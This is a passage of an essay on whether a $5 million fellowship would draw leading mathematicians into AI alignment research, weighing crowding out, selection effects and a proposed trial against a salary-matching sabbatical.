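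His estimate doesn't give the price of recruiting a mathematician, because he studied research money rather than personal pay, and a mathematician has no laboratory to rebuild. She does have to learn new tools, and she falls behind in her old field while doing so. Colbourn thought a week with the core readings might be enough to start, because the field was so young. Aaronson had spent a week in California with a stack of papers, talking to experts, and still didn't know what he would work on.

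Suppose the mathematician earns $250,000 a year. Spending a year on alignment would set back her own research, and she would want $600,000 on top of her salary to make up for that. But she has been reading about alignment at weekends, and the enjoyment of working on it properly for a year would be worth $200,000 to her. If a foundation offers to match her salary, she is $400,000 short and says no. Her refusal isn't an example of crowding out, because the offer hasn't reduced her interest in alignment.

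Now suppose the foundation offers $5 million, which is $4.75 million more than her salary. Subtracting the $600,000 and adding the $200,000 leaves her $4.35 million better off. Even if the offer destroyed her interest completely, she would still be $4.15 million better off, and she would accept.

With numbers like these, lost interest can't explain why someone refuses $5 million. She might refuse because switching would cost her far more than $600,000, because she already has all the money she wants, because she would hate what her colleagues would think, or because she sees the offer as a bribe. Crowding out is a much bigger worry after she accepts, because she could then spend a very expensive year on a problem she no longer enjoys.

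### The fellowship compared with a paid sabbatical

The obvious alternative is a sabbatical in which the funder pays her usual salary and leaves her other terms unchanged. Suppose that in both cases she must work on alignment and has the same freedom within the subject.

| Effect | $5 million for a year | Sabbatical at her usual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Some risk, because the money is an obvious reason for doing the work | Little risk, because she would earn the same without it |
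| Effort | She can work without worrying about money, but nothing makes her work hard | Much the same, though she has more reason to think about her next post |
| Selection | Many accept, whether or not they are interested | Few accept, mostly people who are already interested |
| Image | Colleagues can't tell why she is doing it | Colleagues can see that she isn't doing it for extra pay |

A modestly paid sabbatical is much safer for a scientist's interest in her work than a $5 million fellowship if the main danger is overjustification, in which she comes to believe she is working for the money. But Deci argued that rewards undermine interest when people feel controlled by them. If he is right, a fellowship with few demands might do less damage than a sabbatical with a progress meeting every Monday.

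A guaranteed fee should at least remove most of the risk that a fellow chokes under pressure. Colbourn also considered adding a second $5 million for solving a specified problem, which would bring that risk back. It would also encourage fellows to work on the problem the funder specified, which may be the wrong one in a field this young.

The two offers differ most in whom they attract. Suppose the funder invites 100 mathematicians. Ten are interested enough to come for their usual salary, another sixty would come only for $5 million, and the other thirty would refuse both offers. If the funder can afford ten fellowships, at a total of $50 million, and chooses at random from the seventy who say yes, it will get on average one or two of the ten keenest, even though the money hasn't reduced anyone's interest. The sabbatical would bring in all ten for $2.5 million.

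The case for the fellowship is that one of the sixty may be the person who could solve the problem. A salary-matching sabbatical would never attract her, but she might well become interested once she started. Yudkowsky's objection about judging the work matters a great deal here, because $5 million would be cheap if the funder could recognize her. If it has to choose almost blindly, it will mostly pay for other people to take time off.

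Colbourn was right that a trial would be better than more argument. A funder could invite 160 mathematicians to the two-week retreat, offering half of them their expenses and the other half $100,000 as well. If 20 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would accept, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The fees would come to about $3.2 million, less than the cost of one fellow. If the paid group accepted less often, that would be evidence that money puts such people off. Six months later, the funder could check who was still reading about alignment, although the two offers would have attracted different people.

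### Would $5 million still stand out?

Colbourn had to compare the fee in his plan with what footballers and musicians earn. One reader said it would be a strong argument for the idea if large technology companies found such salaries worth paying. By 2025, Meta's reported offers had far exceeded Colbourn's fee, which was only a little over three times OpenAI's average stock-based pay of $1.5 million.

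The reader's argument is weaker than it seems because the companies hired people who already worked on AI, and they can often measure whether an idea makes a model cheaper or better. A funder who pays a geometer to think about alignment is hiring someone from another field and has no comparable way to measure whether the geometer's ideas help.

High pay at AI companies makes it easier for some scientists to defend accepting a large fee. An AI researcher who accepts $5 million from a charity can tell critics that a company would have paid her as much. That reply would be less convincing from a number theorist whom no AI company had tried to hire.

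AI safety charities have a harder problem with their own staff. In the effective altruists' dispute over salaries, one critic began to worry when pay reached about $150,000, a tenth of OpenAI's average stock compensation. Paying a visiting mathematician $5 million could cause resentment, because she would earn more than thirty times as much as a colleague on $150,000 who had spent years on the problem and had to explain it to her. Colbourn thought a separate fellowship would largely avoid this resentment, but his fellows would still need advice from the lower-paid researchers.

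Shortly before FTX collapsed, its charitable fund announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's views on AI. One of P.'s readers later assumed that the collapse had made a big offer to Tao unaffordable. Since then, AI companies have risen in value and made some of their employees very rich, and a few of Anthropic's early employees could probably pay for several fellowships. Some mathematicians might object to taking money made from AI, much as French mathematicians objected to working with Huawei.

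There still seems to be no public record of anyone offering a Fields medallist millions of dollars to spend a year on alignment. Colbourn has suggested that such offers may be less necessary now that governments have set up AI safety institutes, which also attract talented people.
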